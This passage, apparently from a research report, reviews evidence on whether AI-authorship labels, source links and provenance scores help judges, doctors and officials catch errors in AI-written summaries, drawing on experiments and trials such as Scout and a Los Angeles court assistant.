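People also decide whether to appeal for reasons other than error. Someone with a strong case may lack the money to appeal, and someone with a weak one may appeal to delay payment. The losing party can't see what the judge asked JudgeGPT, and may not realize that an important document played no part in the decision. A clearly written judgment may discourage an appeal that would have succeeded.

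The study's timing limits the evidence further. Mehmood and colleagues had only one year of court data after the training, which ended about nine months after the first judges took the course. The appeals they counted went to other judges within the same trial courts. They could not yet observe High Court reviews or reversals, which may take several years.

They also compared judgments that the same judges wrote before and after the training. A language model preferred the later judgment in about 59 percent of comparisons for the targeted group, against 42 percent for the control group. The combined assessment of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's choices about 71 percent of the time. But this test compared the judgments with each other, not with the evidence in the case, so the model could have preferred a clear, well-reasoned judgment that left out a key witness.

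Reversals would be better evidence than appeals because they show that a higher court found an error, but they only cover cases that reach that court. Courts could learn more, and sooner, by asking other judges to compare a random sample of all judgments, including those nobody appealed, with the full case files. The reviewing judges shouldn't know who had used JudgeGPT.

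## Whether an "AI-generated" label improves decisions

The New York residents who left unsupported statements in AI drafts did not know which drafts came from AI. An authorship label would have given them that information, and supporters of such labels expect readers who have it to be more careful. For the label to improve decisions, four premises have to be true:

1. Readers notice the label.
2. The label changes how much they trust the text.
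3. The change in trust changes what they decide.
4. The change falls on wrong content more than on right content.

Without the fourth premise, a label could change many decisions without improving any. Suppose a hospital marks every chart summary "Written by AI", and the doctor in the invented case trusts the summaries less. She may now question "penicillin allergy", where the model turned an unconfirmed rash into a diagnosis. But if she also doubts a correct statement that the patient takes a blood thinner, the label could do harm. The hospital wants the label to make readers reject wrong content more often without making them reject correct content.

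Of the main experiments on these premises, two tested physicians, one tested people with training in machine learning, and the rest tested members of the public.

### Whether readers notice the label

In experiments, nearly everyone notices an AI label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 American adults a short message in favor of a public policy. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, and 94.6 percent of them later named AI as the author. Among participants who saw no label, 31 percent thought AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore gave most readers information they would otherwise have lacked.

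Even experts have trouble telling whether AI wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate. Each read abstracts of research papers in three versions: the original, one edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. About half the participants had to guess which version they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36 percent), when chance would give 33 percent. They recognized only three of the 33 abstracts that the model had written entirely. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, so even weak AI writing can evidently pass as human.

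*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how 40 people without medical training read 12 health questions with answers. Each answer was labeled as written by a human or by AI. Participants looked at the label more often when it named a human author, and at the answer more often when the label named AI. Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI-labeled text. That is plausible, though readers may also look at a sentence again because it is confusing.

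The labels in these experiments were all prominent, and participants saw them in a single session. A doctor who sees the same label on every summary for a year may stop noticing it, so the experiments support the first premise only for labels that are prominent and new to the reader.

### Whether it changes their trust

Researchers separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text by showing the same answer to some people as human work and to others as AI work, so some labels are false. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in an online survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. *Label Effects* appears to use the same 40 laboratory participants, so its results are not independent confirmation. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

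| Actual author and label | Online survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Human, labeled human | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Human, labeled AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| AI, labeled human | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| AI, labeled AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

In both the survey and laboratory groups, participants trusted the same text less when it was labeled as AI-generated. When the labels were the same, they trusted the AI's answers slightly more than the human professionals' answers. Accurate labels reversed this preference among the survey participants, but the laboratory participants still trusted the AI answers more.

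The label had a small effect of 0.22 points in the survey and 0.13 in the laboratory. Even with an AI label, the answers scored well above the middle of the scale. One survey participant wrote that the AI label made them trust the information less and "view the information more critically". Another said the label did not change how they used the information.

Other research on the public has mostly found similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it. Akpinar and colleagues describe those experiments as measuring trust in the people and organizations that disclosed their use of AI. The loss of trust could deter a doctor from disclosing that she used an AI tool, but a reader who trusts her less can still believe the summary.

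The effect may also depend on what else people are reading. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If the same is true of chart summaries, a label would affect trust more in a hospital where doctors still write some of them than in one where software writes them all.

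In Akpinar and colleagues' study, expert readers who knew who had written an abstract did not trust it less than those who were guessing. On a scale from −2 to 2, fully AI-written abstracts scored 0.54 among readers who knew the author and 0.51 among those who were guessing. For human-written abstracts, the scores were 0.78 and 0.38. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about authorship builds trust, but the result for AI-written abstracts gives this little support, since a difference of 0.03 points is practically zero. Their significance tests also compare each score with a neutral rating instead of comparing the two groups.

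The participants' comments are more relevant to the case for labels. People who didn't know who wrote the abstract looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, and often misread them. Those who knew wrote more about whether the abstract gave numbers and evidence. A label might therefore let readers judge the content instead of guessing who wrote it. But the first group may have looked for signs because the survey asked them to guess the author, which a doctor reviewing a chart isn't asked to do.

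Labels also affect how language models rate answers. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the health answers, and all eight gave higher trust scores to answers labeled as human-written. A hospital that uses one model to check another's summaries should therefore hide the authorship label from the checking model.

### Whether changed trust changes the decision

The most relevant experiment is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients online, using a short history, a chest X-ray they could enlarge and adjust, and advice with suggested findings and a diagnosis. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two.

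Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, and the other half that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions included a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each physician saw the same label throughout. For every patient, they rated the advice on a seven-point scale for agreement, usefulness, trust and whether they would consult the source again, then gave their own diagnosis.

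| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the AI label on ratings | 0.53 points lower | 0.22 points lower (not significant) |
| Effect of the label on correct diagnoses | Not significant | Not significant |
| Physicians who followed wrong advice both times | 28% | 42% |
| Physicians who rejected wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed it came from AI, but they followed it about as often. The quality of the advice mattered far more than its label. The last two rows of the table imply that radiologists diagnosed about half of the wrong-advice cases correctly, and the other physicians about 38 percent. Both groups did nearly 40 percentage points better when the advice was right.

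Gaube and colleagues suggest that the drop in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that radiologists expressed more doubt about AI than they felt. The wording of the labels could be another reason. A radiologist who believed that CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson were equally accurate had no reason to follow one less than the other. A label that says only "Written by AI" leaves readers to judge AI's accuracy for themselves, so it might have a larger effect. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it can't show how adding one changes decisions, which a hospital would need to know before doing so.

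*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up with 223 physicians. All the advice was correct this time, and half of each physician's X-rays had arrows pointing to the problem. The abstract reports that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but in the detailed results the estimated difference was 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, which could easily be chance.

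The AI label increased the number of correct diagnoses. For X-rays without arrows, it roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.10, 95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). When Gaube and colleagues analyzed the specialties separately, the label improved accuracy by only three to four percentage points in each, and neither difference was significant. Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice had the AI label.

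Because all the advice was correct, doctors who agreed with it gave a correct diagnosis. The follow-up therefore suggests that an AI label can make doctors more willing to follow advice, the opposite of what supporters of warning labels expect. If the label also makes them more willing to follow wrong advice, it would add to automation bias, but this experiment could not test that.

A doctor's experience of an AI tool's mistakes may affect her opinion of it more than a label does. For correct advice without arrows, the AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first experiment, where it sometimes made mistakes, and 5.28 in the second, where it made none. The human adviser's rating hardly changed, at 5.28 and 5.26. Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's. The comparison is loose, because the experiments had different participants and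 were two years apart.

Gallegos and colleagues found a similar gap among the public between knowing that a message was AI-generated and acting on that knowledge. They measured support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after participants read the message, and it rose by an average of 9.74 points. The increase differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

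Older participants may be an exception, since they responded less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that any effect of the label would be more likely to appear. But their label described the model as an expert, which may have reassured people. The messages also argued from evidence, and readers may judge such arguments on their merits whoever wrote them.

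Labels can affect some choices. When Akpinar and colleagues showed participants all three versions of an abstract, those who knew who or what had written each version chose the AI-edited one 55 percent of the time, while those who did not know showed no clear preference. But choosing the best of three abstracts depends on taste as well as accuracy. There is little evidence yet from outside online experiments. The registration for *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* describes a field experiment that compares how at least 288 physicians respond when a patient's suggested diagnosis comes from AI or from a friend of a friend.

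### Whether the effect falls on wrong content

An experiment can detect a selective effect only if it includes both correct and incorrect content. *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) included both in social media posts about health, and Gaube and colleagues' first experiment included both in medical advice. The other experiments did not deliberately include errors.

| Experiment | Readers | Planted errors |
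|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 265 physicians | Two of eight cases |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | 223 physicians | None |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 182 members of the public | None |
| Akpinar and colleagues | 69 people with machine-learning training | None |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 members of the public | None |
| Lin and Zhang | 433 members of the public | Four of eight posts |

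Gaube and colleagues found no significant interaction between the label and the accuracy of the advice in either the ratings or the diagnoses, so they had no evidence that the AI label made physicians doubt wrong advice more than right advice. The radiologists could partly tell right advice from wrong, and rated wrong advice about a point lower, but they did this under both labels.

This result doesn't rule out a modest selective effect. Each of the 138 radiologists received wrong advice on two cases, which gives 276 diagnoses, or about 138 under each label. The margin of error for comparing the labels is about 12 percentage points, and larger if a radiologist's two diagnoses tend to be both right or both wrong. The study would probably not have detected a label that helped radiologists reject wrong advice in an extra 5 percent of cases.

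Lin and Zhang's result is worse for labels. In spring 2024, they showed 433 people in China eight posts styled like those on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from expert corrections of health rumors and four from the rumors themselves. Some had a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

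The notice lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.71. Participants rated true posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones without the notice, but on average rated the two about equally with it.

The notice also misled participants with more negative attitudes to AI. It raised the credibility they gave to false posts about food safety by 0.69 points and lowered the credibility they gave to true ones by 0.44, a larger drop than among other participants.

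Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which would make a false post that sounds factual more believable, but also as poor at explaining things, which would make a true post less believable. They did not test this explanation. They also think favorable attitudes to AI in China may have contributed, since Western studies have mostly found that labels lower trust in true and false content alike. The experiment used only four false posts on two topics, and to their knowledge nobody had reported such a pattern before. The result is a good reason to test a label before introducing it, but it is too little evidence to show that labels generally make people believe falsehoods.

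Findings about the public may also not apply to professionals. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool whether or not it was right, but this effect was much weaker in people with clinical training. A doctor might therefore resist a false health claim that misled Lin and Zhang's participants, but an asylum official or judge reading a summary of medical evidence is closer to a layperson.

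#### Why a blanket label is rarely selective

According to the face-evaluation study, a source label "supplies a category" but no evidence about the item itself. If every summary in a hospital is labeled "Written by AI", correct and incorrect claims carry the same label, so a doctor can't use it to tell which claims to doubt.

A label that makes readers doubt all claims equally can do more harm than good. Suppose a doctor reads 100 claims, five of them wrong, and would normally accept them all. A label makes her reject 20 percent of them, regardless of whether they are right. She then rejects one wrong claim and 19 correct ones. More generally, if a share *p* of the claims is wrong, she rejects (1 − *p*)/*p* correct claims for every wrong one. The label is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong claim is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as harmful as ignoring a correct one. This ratio rises from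 19 to 99 as the share of wrong claims falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, so general distrust becomes harder to justify as summaries improve.

The result changes if the doctor responds to doubt by checking the same 20 claims against the chart instead of rejecting them. The label still casts the same doubt on every claim, but after 20 checks she has found the one wrong claim and can keep the 19 correct ones. This is the strongest case for the fourth premise, and it depends on readers having the time and the means to check.

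Some evidence, including the eye-tracking results, suggests that AI labels encourage closer reading. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that participants were most sensitive to differences between styles of advice when the label named AI. When it named an expert, they noticed differences mainly in readability. Accurate labels had modest benefits, while false ones made people worse at matching their trust to the quality of the advice. But participants only reported how much they would rely on the advice, and noticing differences in style doesn't show that they would notice errors.

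Reading a summary more closely also has limits, since most distortions can be found only by comparing it with the source. Even having the source may not be enough. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians had the X-ray in front of them, and the AI label still did not measurably improve their diagnoses.

A label could be more selective if it varied with the risk of error. Lin and Zhang propose adding a second notice that the information "has not been independently verified". In a hospital that checks some summaries against the chart, this notice would show doctors which summaries were unchecked and give them a reason to spend their time on those. Lin and Zhang did not test their proposal, and it would help only if the checks found errors. Other designers want to replace the authorship mark with a display of the supporting evidence, as in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026).

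### Accountability, audit and consent

Supporters of authorship labels can accept all this and still want them, because a label may be worth having even if it changes no decisions. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for a labeling policy, but note that labels could still help people choose what to read.

The accountability argument for labels is that they help investigators after a mistake. Suppose the entry "penicillin allergy" is wrong and a patient suffers because he received a weaker antibiotic. If the entry carries only Dr. Adams's name, an investigator may conclude that she misread the chart. If it also shows that a model wrote it, the investigator can ask whether the model was at fault, whether Dr. Adams had time to check the entry, and who decided to use the tool. Without the label, the investigator may overlook some of the people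 responsible, though the label doesn't settle who they are.

Labeling many summaries lets a hospital audit them. It can compare the error rates of AI and human summaries, and check whether AI summaries lead to worse decisions. Both comparisons require a record of which summaries were AI-generated, but they don't require doctors to notice the labels when making decisions.

Consent concerns the patient or claimant. EMARKETER's *Consumers like messages from physicians, until they find out AI wrote them* reports on a study of more than 1,400 people, who preferred AI-written messages to physicians' own but were more satisfied when told that a physician had written the message, even if that was false. A hospital could use this result to argue against disclosing AI authorship, since patients would be happier. But it also shows that people care who writes to them, which makes it harder to justify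 deciding for them that they don't need to know.

A label alone gives people notice that AI was used, but not a chance to consent. An asylum seeker who learned that an official had used an AI summary could ask to see it and correct it, if the rules allowed that. Otherwise, she would know more but have no more control. Asylum claimants in the UK currently receive no such notice.

Some people consider mandatory labels unfair. About 35 percent of Akpinar and colleagues' participants tended to disagree that authors should always disclose AI use, while 39 percent strongly supported disclosure. One opponent feared that readers' bias for or against AI would influence how they judged the research. The label-swap experiments give that fear some support, because people trusted the same answer less when it carried an AI label. A careful doctor's accurate summary could lose credibility because she disclosed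 using AI.

These three purposes justify recording authorship, but they don't all require the same visible mark. An auditor can use a code that only software reads, a patient needs a notice in plain language, and an investigator needs to know who did what. The doctor should also know who or what wrote the text, since she may have to answer for a decision based on it, and a short authorship label in her summary is a reasonable way to tell her. It would be a mistake to treat that label as a safeguard against errors and reduce other checks because of it. If the Home Office labeled every asylum summary "Written by AI", for example, it would still need specialists to compare the summaries with the transcripts.

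## Links from a summary back to its sources

The Home Office's asylum tool gives no references, so an official who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its basis. A source link saves the reader that search, but only if the software has linked the right passage and the reader opens it.

### How software attaches a link

To summarize a patient's allergies, a typical system works in four steps:

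1. The software searches the chart and retrieves passages that may be relevant, such as the entry about the rash.
2. A language model receives those passages and writes a claim.
3. The software attaches the passage behind the claim as a link.
4. A program or a person checks that the passage supports the claim, and removes or flags the claim if it doesn't.

The order of summarizing and linking can vary, and it affects which errors reach the reader. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that adds the links after the summary is complete. The tool compares each summary sentence with every sentence in the source note and links it to the one closest in meaning. A similarity score of 0.70 or higher counts as "verified".

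Similarity is a weak test of support, however. "Rash after amoxicillin in childhood" omits the word "unconfirmed" from the chart entry, but is so close to it that it could easily pass. The tool also shows only one source sentence per claim, so a reader checking a claim that combines two sentences will see support for only part of it.

Another approach is to choose the evidence before writing anything. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant this way for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against a party that never responded to a lawsuit. Before granting one to a company that buys old debts, the court must check that the company's documents meet a list of legal requirements.

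For each requirement, the assistant retrieves four or ten pages of the filing, and GPT-4.1 copies the relevant quotes. Ordinary text-matching software then looks for each quote in the filing, replaces the model's copy with the exact wording, and discards any quote it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the remaining quotes. An invented quote should fail the matching step, though the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they chose the evidence first than when they wrote the answer and citations together.

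When the software checks for evidence also matters. Duke University's health system developed Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) explains that each claim has a citation that opens an "evidence card" with the relevant part of the record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare fault that the developers found in May 2026. Part of the search could fail partway through, and because the software checked for evidence only once, the model could in principle have answered without any. The developers moved the check to just before the model writes its answer. The check ensures that some evidence exists, but not that it supports every claim.

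### How a link can mislead

A link can lead to the wrong passage, or to so many passages that it saves little searching. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that links explanations of Chinese court judgments to the original text. One participant complained that a link could open several related passages, and that users then had to read them all.

A relevant passage may not fully support the claim that cites it. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) give the example of a summary that values a life insurance policy at $10 million, citing testimony that mentions the figure but not life insurance. A lawyer who clicks the link, sees the figure and moves on will think she has checked the claim. "Penicillin allergy" has the same weakness, as do the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found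 in AI research reports. In each case the source is real and relevant, so the reader has to compare its wording closely with the claim.

A passage can also fully support a claim but be out of date. Gao and colleagues had people check 187 claims that Scout made about five patients. Every claim had some related content in the chart, but six lacked proper support. Two of the six were correct but inadequately cited. The other four, about 2 percent of the total, relied on outdated records or put symptoms in the wrong category. A link to an outdated note could even reassure a doctor, because the note contains the claim. To find the error, she would need the newer note, which the link doesn't lead to.

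Some claims in a summary have no single source passage. Clinicians who tested Scout on discharge summaries in April 2026 found that the model occasionally misread dose descriptions and added them up incorrectly. A reader who followed a link to the original descriptions would not notice the wrong total without redoing the sum. According to Yeh and colleagues, the output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The developers responded by having the model copy medication details word for word and forbidding it to calculate doses.

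### How often readers open links

Most readers of AI answers don't check the links. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated how much they trusted the answers. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five, and some groups saw citations drawn at random from other people's questions. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent.

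Checking references was also rare in a study that asked people to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, following instructions that did not mention the references. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but moved the mouse over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Their average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots.

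Links can raise trust even when readers don't open them. Participants in a study by Ding and colleagues trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust further. One citation raised trust as much as five. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 4,927 American adults, who read AI answers on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Reference links increased trust by about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. A hospital that adds links to its summaries may therefore make doctors trust the summaries more without making them check the sources more often.

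These readers had little at stake, while a doctor may have to answer for harm to a patient. In the 2026 study *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only about 8 percent of the text on average, but they still verified all of it, and the drafts saved them no time. Links can make each check faster, but a doctor who opens all of them may lose much of the time the summary was meant to save.

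A reader can instead open only some of the links. If one of a summary's 20 linked claims is invented, a doctor who opens two links at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. She will do better if she chooses claims that look wrong, but she can still miss a plausible error. Ding and colleagues' participants may have chosen this way, since they gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. It is safer to choose the claims that the decision depends on, such as an allergy when she is about to prescribe an antibiotic.

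Clinicians seem to like working this way. In a test by Parambath and colleagues, 46 clinicians tried the click-to-inspect tool on invented charts and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. One liked being able to "verify the statements that matter" without losing their train of thought. The test did not measure whether the clinicians caught errors.

### A score for the evidence behind a text

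If readers rarely open links, software could examine the sources and display the result. *Beyond "Made with AI"* proposes a panel beside the text that shows how many claims have support, such as "5/5", and lists some of the sources. Behind it is a score called provenance density, which software calculates as follows:

1. A model splits the text into factual claims, and the software searches the web for each one and keeps the top three results.
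2. Each result gets a weight, which is the website's reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's capitalized words that appear in the result. Reputation is 1 for sites such as government agencies and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for the rest.
3. The software adds up the weights for each claim and raises the total to the power of 1.2, which favors claims with several good sources.
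4. It adds the claims together, divides by 5 and uses a mathematical function, the hyperbolic tangent, to keep the result below 1.
5. The model answers the same question five times, and the software multiplies the score by the share of pairs of answers that don't contradict each other.

Cubing gives weak matches very little weight. A page on a reputable site that contains half of the claim's capitalized words gets a weight of 0.125 instead of 0.5. But a page can contain all of those words and still contradict the claim.

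The name "density" is also misleading, because the formula does not divide by the number of claims. Suppose a text makes five claims, each with one perfect match on a reputable site, and the model's five answers agree. The score is 0.76. Adding five invented claims with no matches would leave the score at 0.76. The formula measures total apparent support, so a long text can score well despite many unsupported claims.

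The researchers tested the panel and the formula separately. In the panel test, 81 people each rated three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers set the panel by hand, so it always showed strong support for true texts and none for invented ones.

| What readers saw | True texts | Invented texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
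| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Provenance density panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The panel's effect is very large, at 1.82 standard deviations, but it mainly shows that people follow a signal that is always right. They might follow a wrong one just as readily. The exact differences, including the one for the banner, are also unreliable because the true and invented texts within each condition covered different topics, which could explain some of the difference.

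The real formula did little better than chance when the researchers applied it to 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged wrong. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.535, while guessing gives 0.5. Without the last step, which tests whether the model's answers agree, the AUC was 0.470, so the search for evidence did not help identify wrong answers. One reason is that many web pages repeat popular misconceptions.

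A hospital would search its own charts instead of the web, so its results could be better or worse. But if it displayed a score this unreliable, its doctors could trust claims almost at random and would have less reason to open the links.

### Why links miss omitted facts

Readers can use links to catch an invented claim but not an omitted fact, because the omission has no link. A summary could have a correct link after every sentence and still omit a fact a doctor needs, and the links might make it look more complete than it is.

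Finding omissions requires starting from the source and checking whether the summary includes each important fact. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that does this for depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' testimony before a trial. A model lists the key facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers, then marks each as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. Such a list might mark "rash after amoxicillin in childhood, unconfirmed" as partly present in a summary that says "penicillin allergy", and as missing from one that mentions neither the rash nor an allergy.

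Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with lawyers. A model writes the prototype's list, so the list can omit facts just as a summary can. The list could also be very long, since the depositions they used average about 3,760 lines. If it contains hundreds of missing facts, most of them trivial, a lawyer may overlook an important one.

Following a fixed checklist makes a summary shorter. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart failure patients that follow such a checklist and link key details to the original notes. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. A blank item can prompt a reader to ask about missing information, but no blank will appear for a fact that the checklist's designers did not anticipate.

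#### Highlighting the full source

Software can also highlight important passages in the full source, so the reader can still come across anything it fails to mark. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with summaries. They had 206 law students each read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. They randomly assigned the students to four groups, which had a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in the full text, both, or neither.

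Students with highlighting alone averaged 941 seconds, 30 percent less than the 1,338 seconds for students without AI. Summaries made no significant difference to speed. Students with both took longer than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. All four groups answered between 85 and 88 percent of the factual questions correctly.

The highlighting came from the model that wrote the summaries, with darker shading for words that had more influence on the summary. In a parallel study with the same participants, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change the share of time students spent on each section, even though readers might be expected to skip the unshaded parts.

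They also describe an earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues, in which two attorneys checked AI summaries of complaints before publication. The same kind of highlighting cut the average time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds. A simpler method, which marked words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint, saved no time. The experiment had only two participants and no numerical measure of quality, so it provides little evidence about other readers, but its task is close to that of a doctor checking a chart summary.

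The larger experiment offers only limited support for highlighting in professional work. Its one-sentence summaries couldn't answer detailed questions, and longer ones might have saved time. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints that the model had summarized well, so they did not test whether highlighting helps readers catch a bad summary. Finally, a doctor with hundreds of notes can't read them all, even with good highlighting, whereas a student can read a whole complaint in a few minutes.

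### Trials of tools with source links

The Scout trial tested a linked tool on longer records. Senior physicians in seven specialties set realistic tasks, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Twenty staff members, including physicians and nurses, each completed a task for ten patients, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record alone, starting with one or the other at random. Gao and colleagues instructed them to verify their work with Scout. The senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which came from Scout.

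| Outcome | Record alone | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per patient (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload, out of 100 | 32.8 | 24.1 |

Scout reduced the time by 37.6 percent. Before the trial, Gao and colleagues set half a point on a ten-point scale as the largest acceptable loss of quality. The results ruled out a loss that large in accuracy, completeness or relevance, and completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout.

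The trial can't show how much the links contributed, because nobody used Scout without them. The links probably don't explain the gain in completeness, since they can't reveal a fact missing from the summary. A more likely reason is that the software searched more of the record than a busy person would. The links may have helped participants correct wrong claims, but participants might have scored about as well in less time with a version of Scout without citations.

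Participants also rated their own performance about five points lower on a 100-point scale with Scout, even though the physicians' scores were no worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. Some doubt could be useful if it leads doctors to open the evidence cards. By early August 2026, 2,635 people at Duke had completed 80,465 tasks with Scout, about 40 percent of which were requests to summarize or synthesize information.

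Chen and colleagues' smaller experiment also found a gain in speed. Sixteen people without legal training answered questions about one court judgment using an ordinary PDF and another using the linked tool. They took 14.7 minutes with the PDF and 10.4 with the tool, but their answers were not reliably better with the tool. The researchers had checked the explanations and links by hand, so participants faced fewer errors than they might in ordinary use. Participants later rated the PDF higher on average than the tool for how easily they could verify information.

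In a trial of the Los Angeles assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review debt cases and gave half of them the assistant. The students with the assistant were faster and more accurate. For each requirement, it showed a recommendation, a short explanation and the supporting quotes, so students could read the evidence without clicking, and they could also open the original page.

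On average, students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly and spent about 37 seconds on each, compared with 88 percent and 49 seconds for students without it. Accuracy rose most when they had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. It hardly changed when they had to check whether the amounts in two documents matched.

The assistant's fixed list of requirements also helps with omissions, because the assistant has to answer each one. But a quote can only show that a filing contains something, so if the assistant reports that a required document is missing, a student still has to search the filing to be sure.

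Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some on points that students working alone got right. The quotes may have limited this automation bias. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations that let people check the evidence reduced reliance on wrong advice, while free-form explanations increased it. Their own trial can't show whether the quotes had this effect, because every student with the assistant also had the quotes.

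The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend an average of about four. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in one sample, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Staff who miss such defects now could benefit more than the students did, but they would have less time to compare each recommendation with its quotes.

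## Where the label is lost before the decision

The law students in the Los Angeles trial had the evidence on screen while they judged each requirement. Professionals often decide hours or weeks after reading a summary, or from a colleague's note based on it. Label survival means that the information in a label is still present when somebody makes the decision, and that they notice, remember and use it.

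### The stages of label survival

Suppose the summary lists "penicillin allergy" under the label "AI summary, not checked against the chart". A doctor reads it in the morning, prescribes an antibiotic that evening and then writes her own note. The label has to pass through five stages, each dependent on the one before.

| Stage | If the label survives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | The label appears above the summary | The screen shows the summary alone |
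| Noticed | The doctor reads the label | She has seen it on every summary for a year and skips it |
| Remembered | That evening, she knows the allergy came from an unchecked summary | She remembers only the allergy |
| Used | She asks the patient or opens the chart before prescribing | She means to check but has no time |
| Carried into the new record | She writes "penicillin allergy, from an unchecked AI summary" | She writes "penicillin-allergic" |

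A doctor can use a label without changing her decision. If she asks the patient about the rash because of the label and still chooses the second-line antibiotic, the label was not lost at the fourth stage.

Even moderate losses add up quickly. Suppose a hospital attaches labels to 95 percent of its summaries. Doctors notice 70 percent of those labels, remember 60 percent of the ones they notice, and use 30 percent of the ones they remember. The share of summaries whose label plays a part in the decision is then:

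0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12

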